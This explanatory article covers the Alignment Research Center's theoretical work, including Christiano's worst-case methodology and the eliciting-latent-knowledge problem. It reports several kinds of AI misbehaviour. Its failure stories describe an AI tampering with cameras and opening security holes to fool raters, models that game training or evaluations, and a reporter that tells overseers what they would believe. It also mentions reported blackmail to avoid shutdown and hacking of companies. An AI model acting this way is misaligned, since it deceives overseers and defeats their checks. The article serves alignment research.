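# The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work: worst-case alignment research and the people who funded it

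## What is the Alignment Research Center, and why does its theory work look surprising?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, founded it in 2021. While many groups in the field train and test models, ARC's researchers mostly write definitions, look for counterexamples and try to prove things about neural networks, the large systems of simple arithmetic behind modern AI. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there, recalls its reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract".

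Christiano (2021) introduced ARC in *Announcing the alignment research center* on 27 April 2021. That December, ARC published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including things its human trainers cannot check. A prize contest for ideas about ELK followed in early 2022, and a paper on heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof, came out in November 2022. ARC also set up a team, ARC Evals, to test leading companies' models for dangerous abilities. That team later became a separate nonprofit, METR, which describes its origins in the short biography *Paul Christiano*. Christiano left ARC to work on AI safety for the US government and returned in 2026 as executive director. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

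### What alignment means here

Researchers use the word "alignment" in several senses, and ARC's is narrow. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." If an assistant buys apples because they believe the boss likes them, Christiano would call the assistant aligned even if the boss prefers oranges. Better information would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Similarly, an aligned AI can misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, make a moral mistake or even build an unaligned AI by accident.

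Christiano conceded that this definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody knows quite how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine-learning system. He thought it would be a mistake to equate the system's motive with the objective its training optimized, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximize their number of descendants. He found "what H wants" even harder to define. But the definition does separate the problem from related ones, so a person could solve it without first working out what is good for humanity and without making the AI more competent.

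The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its home page that powerful models could do harm if they tried to manipulate and deceive people. Its goal, which it calls intent alignment, is to train them to be helpful and honest instead. ARC expects that modern techniques, if scaled up far enough, would lead to severe misalignment by default.

### Theory and experiment

Two papers show how differently people go about this. Karnofsky, in *AI alignment research links*, put them side by side while the ELK contest was open. (Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, then sat on ARC's board and is married to a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI company behind one of the papers, so he had a stake in both.)

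The Anthropic paper is empirical work, based on training or running models and measuring what they do. The researchers put a 4,600-word text, made up of 14 invented conversations, before every question they asked a language model. Earlier work had found that larger models could be less truthful than small ones, apparently because they are better at repeating popular misconceptions. Anthropic's team saw the same effect and found that the added text removed it. The model also often avoided harmful behavior even though none of the conversations showed anyone refusing a dangerous request, a result that would be hard to discover by reasoning alone.

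ARC's paper on ELK is theoretical, so its results come from argument, definition and, where possible, proof. Suppose people train an AI to answer questions and reward it whenever its answer matches the one a human judge thinks is right. The AI could learn to tell the truth, or it could learn to give whatever answer the judge would give. Both habits produce the same answers on every question the judge understands, so no reward or test on those questions can tell them apart. They differ only on questions the judge doesn't understand, which is where the truth matters most. This reasoning doesn't require training a model, and it applies to models that do not exist yet.

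Karnofsky found the example worrying because an AI with the wrong habit could pass a great many tests, so experiments seemed badly suited to catching it. But he also complained that theorists in such a young field can easily spend years on what he called "fake progress". People running experiments find out fairly soon whether an idea worked, while theorists have no such signal. ARC's remedy is to reject any method as soon as someone can describe a plausible way for it to fail.

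Experimental and theoretical work overlap in practice, since experimenters need ideas to test and theorists can try a conjecture on a small network. They differ in whether the conclusion rests mainly on experimental results or on theoretical argument.

### Prosaic alignment and the program before it

Before ARC was founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit, already had a well-known program of theoretical alignment research. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes that program in detail.

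Soares and Fallenstein drew a lesson from an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, had to produce an oscillator. The winning design used the printed tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found this design if the experimenters had simulated only the parts of the board that seemed relevant. A machine smarter than its makers could find far stranger solutions. Soares and Fallenstein therefore held that good behavior in even extensive tests gives too little assurance, and that designers also need a formal understanding of what problem the system has to solve and why this particular system solves it.

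The second half of that must wait until the system exists, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that work on the first half could start at once. They took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon showed in 1950 that a program can treat the game as a tree of possible moves and search back through it. The whole tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of the tree, nobody could explain why a practical chess program ought to work. MIRI wanted an equivalent idea for intelligence in general. It asked how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should reason about another agent cleverer than it is. Soares and Fallenstein chose such questions because almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise them, whatever its design.

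In a 2016 essay, Christiano considered the possibility that engineers might reach human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, mainly neural networks and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), without anyone discovering anything deep about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI. Prosaic alignment means aligning such systems without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

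He gave the example of an automated organization trained to maximize its own profit. It might make and sell widgets more cheaply than any human firm, but it might also influence government policy or extort its rivals if that increased its profit. A computer can calculate profit easily enough to use it as a reward, but nobody had a way to do the same with human wishes.

Christiano argued that not knowing what future AI will look like is a real disadvantage for alignment research, but not a reason to wait. Suppose that each possible design would need a completely different approach to alignment, which is the worst case for his argument, and that the most likely design has a probability of one in four. Research on that design now has a one in four chance of being useful. Knowing the design in advance would make the research certain to be useful, and so at most four times as productive. More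 generally, if the most likely design has probability *p*, knowing the design in advance speeds up progress by a factor of at most 1/*p*. Christiano expected the actual speedup to be smaller because existing proposals depended only weakly on such details.

Some MIRI researchers believed that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano thought nobody could be confident of that, because showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible one. He added that if the researchers were right, people would need to know, because they would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

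In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) reread the essay ten years later and judged it a good description of 2026, but he thought he had underrated scientific understanding of existing methods compared with inventing new ones.

In the essay, "prosaic" describes the machine and leaves open how people should study it, so the word doesn't mean "experimental". In 2016 Christiano thought that the leading proposals were so undeveloped that researchers would need good ideas before they could know which experiments to run. ARC does theory about ordinary neural networks, whereas MIRI's early program did theory about ideal agents and the company laboratories study ordinary neural networks by experiment.

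### The claim that optimists neglect theory

If a common picture of the field were right, ARC would hardly exist. In that picture, people who think alignment is tractable put their effort and money into experiments, and only those who think present methods are hopeless turn to theory.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) left room for theory but expected "empirically grounded" research to matter most, because rapid progress in science usually needs close contact with the thing under study. Anthropic also tied its priorities to how hard the problem proves to be. If safety turns out to be quite tractable, it wrote, its most valuable work may be on methods for training better-behaved models. If the problem is harder, it will depend more on the science of checking whether models are aligned. That science is also largely experimental, so by Anthropic's reasoning a harder problem is not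 a reason to turn to theory. Its case for experiments rests on how science advances, and would apply at most levels of difficulty.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, fits the expected pattern better, since his optimism comes from experiments and it is no surprise that he wants to run more of them. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, he said he was hopeful because researchers had an angle of attack they could "actually iterate on". By January 2026 he was more hopeful still, citing results from automated audits in which one AI model tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that newer models did much better on these audits than those of six months before. A modest set of new training material also reduced the rate of one kind of misbehavior, which had included blackmailing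 people to avoid a shutdown, to about zero.

How much ARC's existence counts against the claim that people who think alignment is tractable neglect theory depends on the version of the claim. If all such optimists are supposed to neglect theory, a single clear counterexample refutes the claim, and ARC is an obvious candidate, provided that the people behind it really were optimists. If only most of them are, one small nonprofit cannot settle the matter, which requires counting researchers and dollars across the whole field. A third version says that believing alignment is tractable makes experiments the better investment. Optimists' funding choices would not settle this, because they might have paid for theory by mistake, or neglected it only because they lacked people able to do the work or found experiments easier to evaluate.

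A tractability optimist thinks that people can probably solve the alignment problem with achievable effort, but may still think the danger is great. As Leike put it, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the news site Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, believes that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He thinks effort can reduce the risk a great deal, but 7% is still alarming. Christiano would not count as an optimist if the test were a low estimate of risk, whatever he thinks about whether the problem has a solution. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months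 later he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

Expecting advanced AI to come from present methods also does not make someone an optimist. A person who expects this and agrees with the MIRI researchers that such systems are probably impossible to align has an outlook about as bleak as any in the field. Christiano himself was not especially sure of prosaic AI when he started working on it. In 2016 he argued only that its probability was above 10%, which he thought was enough to justify the effort.

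The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says on its home page that it expects to stay with theoretical problems until it has either grown enough to branch out or "become more pessimistic about tractability". Treating pessimism as a reason to stop conflicts more directly with the common picture of theory as a refuge for people who have given up on present methods, because on that picture growing pessimism should push an organization toward theory.

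## Why demand that an alignment method work in the worst case?

Most ideas for aligning AI depend on what neural networks happen to learn, how they apply it in new situations, and how both change as the networks grow. Christiano hoped to find a method that would work without knowing any of this. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes his search for training methods with no plausible route to "egregious misalignment", his term for when an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

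The demand covers only egregious misalignment. Christiano thought it would be hard to guarantee, for example, that an AI never breaks any law. When a reader objected that egregious misalignment is what optimization produces by default, he compared it to a computer that sends its owner's keystrokes to a stranger because the owner unzipped a malicious file. That also happens by default, but good code should prevent it whatever the facts about file compression turn out to be. If someone asked him for a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, though, he would first wonder why that should be possible.

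### How a proposal fails on paper

The work alternates between proposing a training method and telling a story about how it could fail, and the same researcher may do both or leave the second to a colleague. In the story, the method might produce an egregiously misaligned AI, or it might cost so much that nobody would use it. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it must not contradict anything the researchers know about the world. One such story is enough reason to revise or abandon the proposal.

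In Christiano's example, an AI observes the world through cameras. Its developers train a network to predict what the cameras will show after any given action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos would get high ratings.

To find a case where this proposal fails, Christiano supposed that the network understands the world better than the people rating the videos. Some plan might involve quietly gathering resources and using them to tamper with the cameras, so that the footage shows a better future than any the AI could really bring about, and the raters would score it highly. He then filled in details to see whether the story was consistent. The plan might involve changing some configuration files to open a security hole and sending an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Christiano didn't know when a real system would do this, or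 whether one ever would, but he saw no contradiction in the story and rejected the method.

Christiano also found a case in which the obvious repair, giving the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they missed, would fail. The network may have found its model of the world by searching through a vast number of possible models, and nobody can split that search into pieces small enough for an assistant to redo. The assistants then can't tell the raters what is happening out of the cameras' view, such as what code is running on a distant computer. Developers who refused to rely on a model they can't inspect would lose its valuable predictions and fall behind competitors who do rely on such models.

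Christiano next tried searching only among models of the world that a person could understand. As a failure story, he imagined an AI that simulates everything atom by atom and reads the camera data off the simulation, without working out how atoms relate to the things people care about. This time the failure story turned out to be impossible, because the simulated world would have to contain, in full detail, the computer running the simulation. But the problem returned if the AI used a model that was less detailed than atoms but still alien to people, so he went back to fixing the method. ARC took up this problem later that year in its report on ELK.

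When Christiano can't break a proposal, he makes it more precise, because a detailed method is easier to break than a vague one. If he still can't break it, people should build it and see how it works. If he has broken every method he can think of, he goes back to the failure stories. He either looks for a reasonable assumption about the world that would rule them out, or tries to combine them into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

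Theorists who design algorithms work in much the same way. To show that a procedure for searching a network is slow, a theorist might imagine two dense clusters joined by only two links, usually without needing to write out the whole network. Early cryptographers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret, and only gradually turned these into formal definitions. Christiano conceded one large difference, which is that a theorist can specify the network completely if anyone doubts the example, but nobody can do that for a story about the world.

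This leaves a lot to judgment. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the method but asked in a comment how Christiano decided that a story was good enough to justify abandoning an approach. People had known of hard cases for AI assistants since about 2016, such as translating between two languages with helpers who each know only one, and the newer objection looked to Shah like a clearer statement of the old one. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. He had probably always been able to tell such a story about this approach, he said, but until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He saw no clear line between changing a method heavily and replacing it.

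### What the high standard buys

One benefit of a worst-case standard is speed. The Alignment Research Center says its standard lets it rule out most algorithms on paper, without implementing them. Finding one way for a method to fail is often much easier than predicting how it would behave in practice, and researchers can consider simple, extreme cases because the method is supposed to work in those too.

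Christiano also expected a method that survived this treatment to have a good chance of working on future systems. An experiment on a 2021 model is direct evidence about 2021 models, and applying the result to larger ones takes further argument, but a failure story can involve a model far more capable than any that exists. Christiano would dismiss a story if its imaginary model was too weak, since nobody needs to align a system that can't speak or roughly understand what people want.

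The rule against methods with a large alignment tax, meaning extra cost or lost performance, matters just as much. Without it, a researcher could answer almost any failure story by having the AI do less. Developers who accept a large tax may also lose out to developers who don't, so a safe method could go unused. Christiano allowed that theory might only show that the tax has some upper limit. People would still need experiments to find out whether an aligned system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unaligned one.

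Christiano expected a surviving method to have, at best, some convincing arguments and several years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof of safety. Those failed attempts are evidence that the method is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the people looking can imagine failures.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method that works in the worst case at 25–50%. Many people told him this was far too high, arguing that any algorithm will surely go badly wrong under some conditions. He admitted that feasibility was among his biggest worries and that his number came from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One of them was that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He thought worst-case alignment was more like those problems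 than the messy practical alignment problem is, although nobody has stated it nearly as precisely.

### How this fits prosaic AI

Christiano expected prosaic AI. If engineers will build advanced AI with gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights bit by bit to reduce its errors, then researchers already know which procedure they have to make safe. But they don't know what sort of network it will produce at a much larger scale. So instead of studying how today's networks behave, he kept the training procedure fixed and let the imagined network be almost anything that procedure might find.

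Christiano also took encouragement from modern machine learning. Its main algorithms are simple, look good in theory and keep working as people scale them up, which makes it more plausible that a simple alignment method could do the same.

His 2016 essay on prosaic AI nevertheless became a founding text for experimenters. *“Prosaic AI alignment”: 10 years later* (Morgan S, 2026) credits it with setting the standard way of thinking in an increasingly empirical field, "even if people forgot the original arguments". One of those arguments was that people could build prosaic AI without learning anything that made alignment easier. Someone who accepts this has a reason to think ahead even while the systems are available to experiment on. The less people can learn about later systems from earlier ones, the stronger that reason is.

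### The case for experiments

The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Suppose that networks trained on stories about honest assistants nearly always become honest in other settings too. Developers could then align them easily, but a worst-case researcher would have discarded the method, because it is easy to describe a network that learns to act honestly only in situations like those in the stories. In January 2026, Jan Leike reported that a method of this sort had cut one kind of misbehavior to about zero using some new training material.

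Experience can also make a feared case look much less likely. Some researchers worried that pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, could by itself produce a model with coherent harmful goals. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and his coauthors argued in early 2023 that it would more likely produce a predictor than an agent. This has stayed true as models have grown substantially, and Hubinger reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he has lowered his probability for the danger from 5–10% to 1–5%. By ARC's standard, though, a story with a 1% probability can still be plausible, so a method that relied on harmless pre-training would remain suspect.

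Hubinger's example supports only part of the empiricists' case. He calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and remains very worried about later ones.

Anthropic and Leike argue more broadly that people learn faster from experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith adds that he thinks people can evaluate alignment research more easily when it has experimental results or formal methods behind it than when it is purely conceptual. By that standard, a formal theorem is easier to evaluate than the informal stories ARC's method starts with, such as the one about cameras.

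Christiano had already answered some of this in *My research methodology*. Many people told him that the networks in his failure stories were absurdly unrealistic, since no real one will learn to simulate physics atom by atom or to reason purely from a list of axioms. He replied that powerful networks will probably still take steps that resemble deduction or physical modeling, and he doubted that a method that failed on simple thinking would work on complicated thinking. A bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons that people can understand, but less likely to be fully understandable. He hadn't seen any alignment method that worked because a network was complicated.

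This doesn't fully answer the objection, because real networks differ from hypothetical ones in their tendencies as well as their complexity. A training method can exploit a tendency to generalize honesty from one setting to another, for example, without relying on complexity.

A better reply is that a habit may not last. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them. A system whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so it would get good test results and training would reinforce that goal. Experiments on weaker models could miss this completely. ARC wants a method that doesn't depend on catching the behavior in a test. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to use facts about what a model has learned to estimate how often it would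 fail catastrophically, even if nobody has an example of it failing.

Christiano wanted theory to proceed in parallel with experiments, not replace them. In 2021 he put the chance at perhaps 50% that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. He thought experiments might turn up surprises that changed how people think about alignment, or facts that made it easier. Even if ARC found a really good algorithm on paper, he expected that making it run in practice would take orders of magnitude more work than the theory.

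### Theory as a backup plan

By 2026 there was far more experimental work to build on, and Christiano begins his case for theory in *Returning to ARC* with what that work might fail to do. He sorts most current alignment research into three groups.

Some researchers study how misalignment arises in training and adjust the process so that models generalize better. These efforts could all fail together if very capable models reliably end up "training-gaming" (doing whatever training is most likely to reinforce) however developers set up the training. Others try to prevent harmful behavior with monitors and other controls, or by removing the incentive for it during training. This will probably stop working once people can't recognize a harmful action even after someone points it out, and nobody knows when that will happen.

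The remaining family of methods is meant to detect misalignment, through better tests or by looking inside models, but detecting a problem doesn't fix it. Developers who find one can put more effort into training and controls, which may have stopped working by then, or they can slow down, which gets harder to sustain over time.

Methods within a family may share a weakness and so fail together. If ten methods each had an even chance of failing, and failed independently, all ten would fail only about one time in a thousand. If they all depended on the same unknown fact about how models generalize, all ten would fail half the time, and adding an eleventh of the same kind would hardly help.

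Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without having it take over. This is close to his overall estimate of the risk of AI takeover, but he calls that partly a coincidence, because developers might badly apply methods that are good enough in principle, or existing methods might break down and people might find something else in time. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The two views are compatible, because approaches that are each unlikely to work alone can still have decent odds together.

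One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought the 20–30% figure made little sense. Christiano's post says that modern AI systems are not aligned with what people intend, so the commenter asked how the methods that produced them could have a 70–80% chance of lasting until AI is superhuman. Christiano answered that today's systems won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He considered the second point one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

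The commenter also doubted that the field had any real alignment techniques. The commenter thought that most of the work consists of building training exercises loosely associated with good behavior, and that models turn out much as one would expect if developers had trained them only to be useful. As evidence, the commenter said that companies had invested very different amounts in alignment, yet their models had caused security incidents at roughly similar rates. The commenter added that supervision was so poor that models had hacked several outside companies for weeks before anyone noticed.

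Christiano said he does count adjusting those exercises as a technique, along with training on documents about intended behavior and using an AI to monitor deployed models. He also had more confidence in such changes than the commenter did. Their disagreement barely weakens his argument for a backup, because if the commenter is right, existing methods are more likely to fail than Christiano thinks, and an alternative is worth more.

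Whether to prepare that alternative now is a separate question, since people could wait until existing methods fail and then look for new ones with the help of much better AI. Christiano expects that even a successful effort to gain time would add months or years, probably not decades. Immediate threats would take up much of people's attention, and AI systems might still produce "slop" when asked for conceptual research. Carlsmith's point about checking favors ARC here. If AI can most safely take over the research that people find easiest to evaluate, human preparation would save the most time on conceptual work, though people would also have the most trouble telling whether they had made progress on it.

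Christiano also doesn't expect much inspiration from watching existing methods fail. A model that tries to hack a company to earn a reward and a model that tries to overthrow a government could behave in basically the same way, except that the second is smarter. He concludes that people can do much of the necessary thinking in advance.

He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan, but gives it low odds of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks it would probably still work if training-gaming turned out to be unavoidable, whereas other approaches depend on some adjustment to training to prevent it. This reasoning applies the worst-case standard from 2021 to the specific fear of training-gaming.

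But he no longer asks for theory to have a large share of the field. In a footnote to the post, he writes that scientific understanding, which he had underrated in 2016, should now make up "the large majority of work on AI alignment", with "a bit of effort" going to the best prospects for fundamentally new methods.

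## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and why do simple training methods fail at it?

An AI that tampers with its own cameras had already defeated one of Christiano's proposals on paper. In December 2021 the same problem became the subject of ARC's first technical report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to tell people what it knows about events the cameras don't show. (Mark Xu worked with Christiano at ARC. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization.)

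### A diamond, a camera and a thief

Their example is a high-security building, the SmartVault, with a diamond inside. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the defenses are so complex that only an AI can operate them. The AI uses a neural network called the predictor, which takes some footage and a sequence of actions the building could take, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. As in Christiano's earlier example, the AI then looks for the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

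Suppose a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens, as in the retelling on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The thief leaves with the diamond, but the video still looks right and the AI gets a perfect score. The AI may be capable of stopping the thief, but it chooses actions by how the video will look, so it will help the thief if that produces a good video more reliably than fighting does.

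Christiano and colleagues thought extra cameras were sensible but didn't want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might get around all of them at once. They also didn't want people to have to keep installing sensors forever to protect a diamond from its security system.

The owner could instead ask the predictor. It had correctly forecast that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft, which it could hardly have done without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If the owner could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject every plan that led to a "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

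### Two reporters with the same score

Developers would add a reporter to the predictor, an extra output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and learns to answer questions in words. The simplest way to train it is to put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including any clumsy tampering, and mark the reporter's answers right or wrong. They then hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor's calculations already capture what is going on and the reporter only has to put it into words.

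But a reporter could also get full marks by working out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and giving that as its answer. The ARC report calls this reporter the human simulator. The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into words. The table below gives each reporter's answer to the question about the pedestal. The screen, on which the thief plays a film of the undisturbed room, comes from a later ARC post, *ELK prize results*.

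| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people judge correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief puts up the screen slowly and steals it | A screen going up, then the diamond | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief puts up the screen between two camera frames and steals it | The diamond throughout | No | "No" | "Yes" |

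Both reporters are right in the first three cases, so they get the same score. They differ in the last one, where nobody watching could tell that anything had happened. That case shouldn't be in the training data, because people can't label it reliably. If it is included by mistake, somebody will label it "yes" and training will favor the human simulator.

The direct translator can never score higher than the human simulator when people supply the training labels. Each label records what a person believes about the case, so the human simulator matches every label. The direct translator reports the predictor's latent knowledge, so it matches a label only where that knowledge agrees with the person's belief. The two score equally if people judge every training case correctly, and otherwise the direct translator scores lower.

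Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that an AI could learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible under its training objective simulates the evaluators. If they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable AI over another may still produce one that simulates them. The proofs assume that the AI and its developers describe the world using the same variables, so the problem exists even when nobody has to translate between two ways of describing the world.

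The result for perfect evaluators shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely that is. It also doesn't apply to a training method that favors honest reporters for some reason other than their behavior in training. In much of its report, ARC looks for such a reason.

### Two networks of beliefs

To say exactly what each reporter does, Christiano and colleagues needed an assumption about how the predictor works. They imagined it as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. For example, whether a thief is in the room affects whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which affects what the camera shows. Calculating the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the values of the observed ones is called inference.

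This picture also gives people a Bayes net, but with different variables from the predictor's. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond, checks which of the person's values its location falls under, and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the video and the vault's actions from the predictor's network, then does inference in the human network to work out what the person would believe.

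### Better-informed judges

It might help if the judges knew more. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weak points. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the case correctly, but a reporter that simulated the observer would get it wrong.

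Unfortunately, a reporter could simulate an observer who checks all hundred. It would then agree with the operator except when even the predictor had missed the trick, and in those cases the direct translator would be wrong too. But the reporter would still miss an attack that lies outside human understanding, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about.

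AI assistants could help people discover such properties by running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these assistants would be honest and still found a counterexample. Gradient descent might find an accurate model of the world using much less compute than anything resembling science would need. They compared a more powerful AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does, which could easily take far more compute to train. If the alignment tax has to stay small, people might never understand the world as well as the predictor models it.

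People could then let gradient descent improve their beliefs directly. In a scheme called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to the human network that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. People then adopt the change and use it to label harder cases. But the best network might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was safe.

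This is the problem of ontology identification, finding out how an AI's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described learning this mapping as the core difficulty. MIRI's researchers had been interested in the problem long before, and ARC wrote in its report that they deserved significant credit. Earlier work was often about how an agent's goals should carry over when its own picture of the world changes, whereas ARC asked about a network trained by gradient descent, and only about cases as simple as sensor tampering.

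The usual example of a mismatch is an AI that represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found this case useful for building examples but didn't think it very likely. They worried more about a model whose parts match nothing a person would recognize as a concept. Large language models already contained some structures that researchers could identify and many that they couldn't.

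People might be able to understand an AI's model without inventing it themselves. If aliens handed over the code for a simulation of our universe, people might work out which parts of it were tables and chairs much faster than they could have discovered the code. The right correspondence between the AI's model and human concepts might be obvious once someone found it. But ARC had no general account of how people would recognize it, and a naive search for a correspondence that gives good answers could find the human simulator again.

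ELK also covers predictors more complicated than a Bayes net. For instance, a predictor might train a smaller model inside itself to handle some part of the world, and that model would have its own latent knowledge. ARC gave such cases little space in its report because it wanted to solve the simpler case first. It was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

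### Penalties for the wrong reporter

ARC concluded that better data probably wouldn't be enough. Its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, told entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and make training depend on the model's structure as well as its behavior. One way to do this is to minimize

*error on the labeled questions* + λ × *penalty*,

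where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters make no errors, training should prefer the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

Penalizing complexity is an obvious way to favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but it can fail when the predictor is large. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's terms to human ones. However, that mapping can grow with the predictor, while the model of people stays the same size.

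Christiano and colleagues worked this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. They imagined people who see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker and collide. The predictor tracks individual cells. To report on an object, the direct translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, so its dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules people use to predict the objects grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be the simpler reporter.

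Penalizing **slowness** looked more promising. The human simulator must do inference in the entire human network to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This advantage could last as predictors grow if the training questions were hard enough. But with 10¹³ variables in the predictor's network, even looking up and combining the relevant ones could take a long time, and inference in the much smaller human network might be quick by comparison.

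To make the idea work, someone would have to find questions that are hard for the human simulator but easy for the direct translator. An encrypted message wouldn't help, because neither could read it. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such questions exist, and said this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

**Depending on too much of the predictor** may also reveal a human simulator. The video is the last thing the predictor computes. Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and later the screen rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera. So developers could penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, as well as for its own.

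In the counterexample, a more careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still not take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping at this point and answering "safe". If that shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it.

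Other versions would let the reporter see only a small, fixed set of the predictor's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. According to the Alignment Research Center, this fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences in an internal language, in whatever order it inferred them. Information about the diamond would then have no fixed location where an honest reporter could find it. Letting the reporter select which activations to read brings back the problem of the careful thief.

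A related penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspicious Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. A translator who renders it as smoothly as everything else is making things up. The human simulator should fail such a test because it needs only the video from the predictor, and so works with almost any predictor. But it could avoid the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This takes little memory if a few simple rules generate the whole predictor, just as the same physical laws govern any number of atoms.

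A common suggestion among entries to the 2022 contest was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI. The developers train a second model to guess the predictor's activations using those answers. The human simulator's answers contain no information about hidden events, so they should be less useful than truthful answers.

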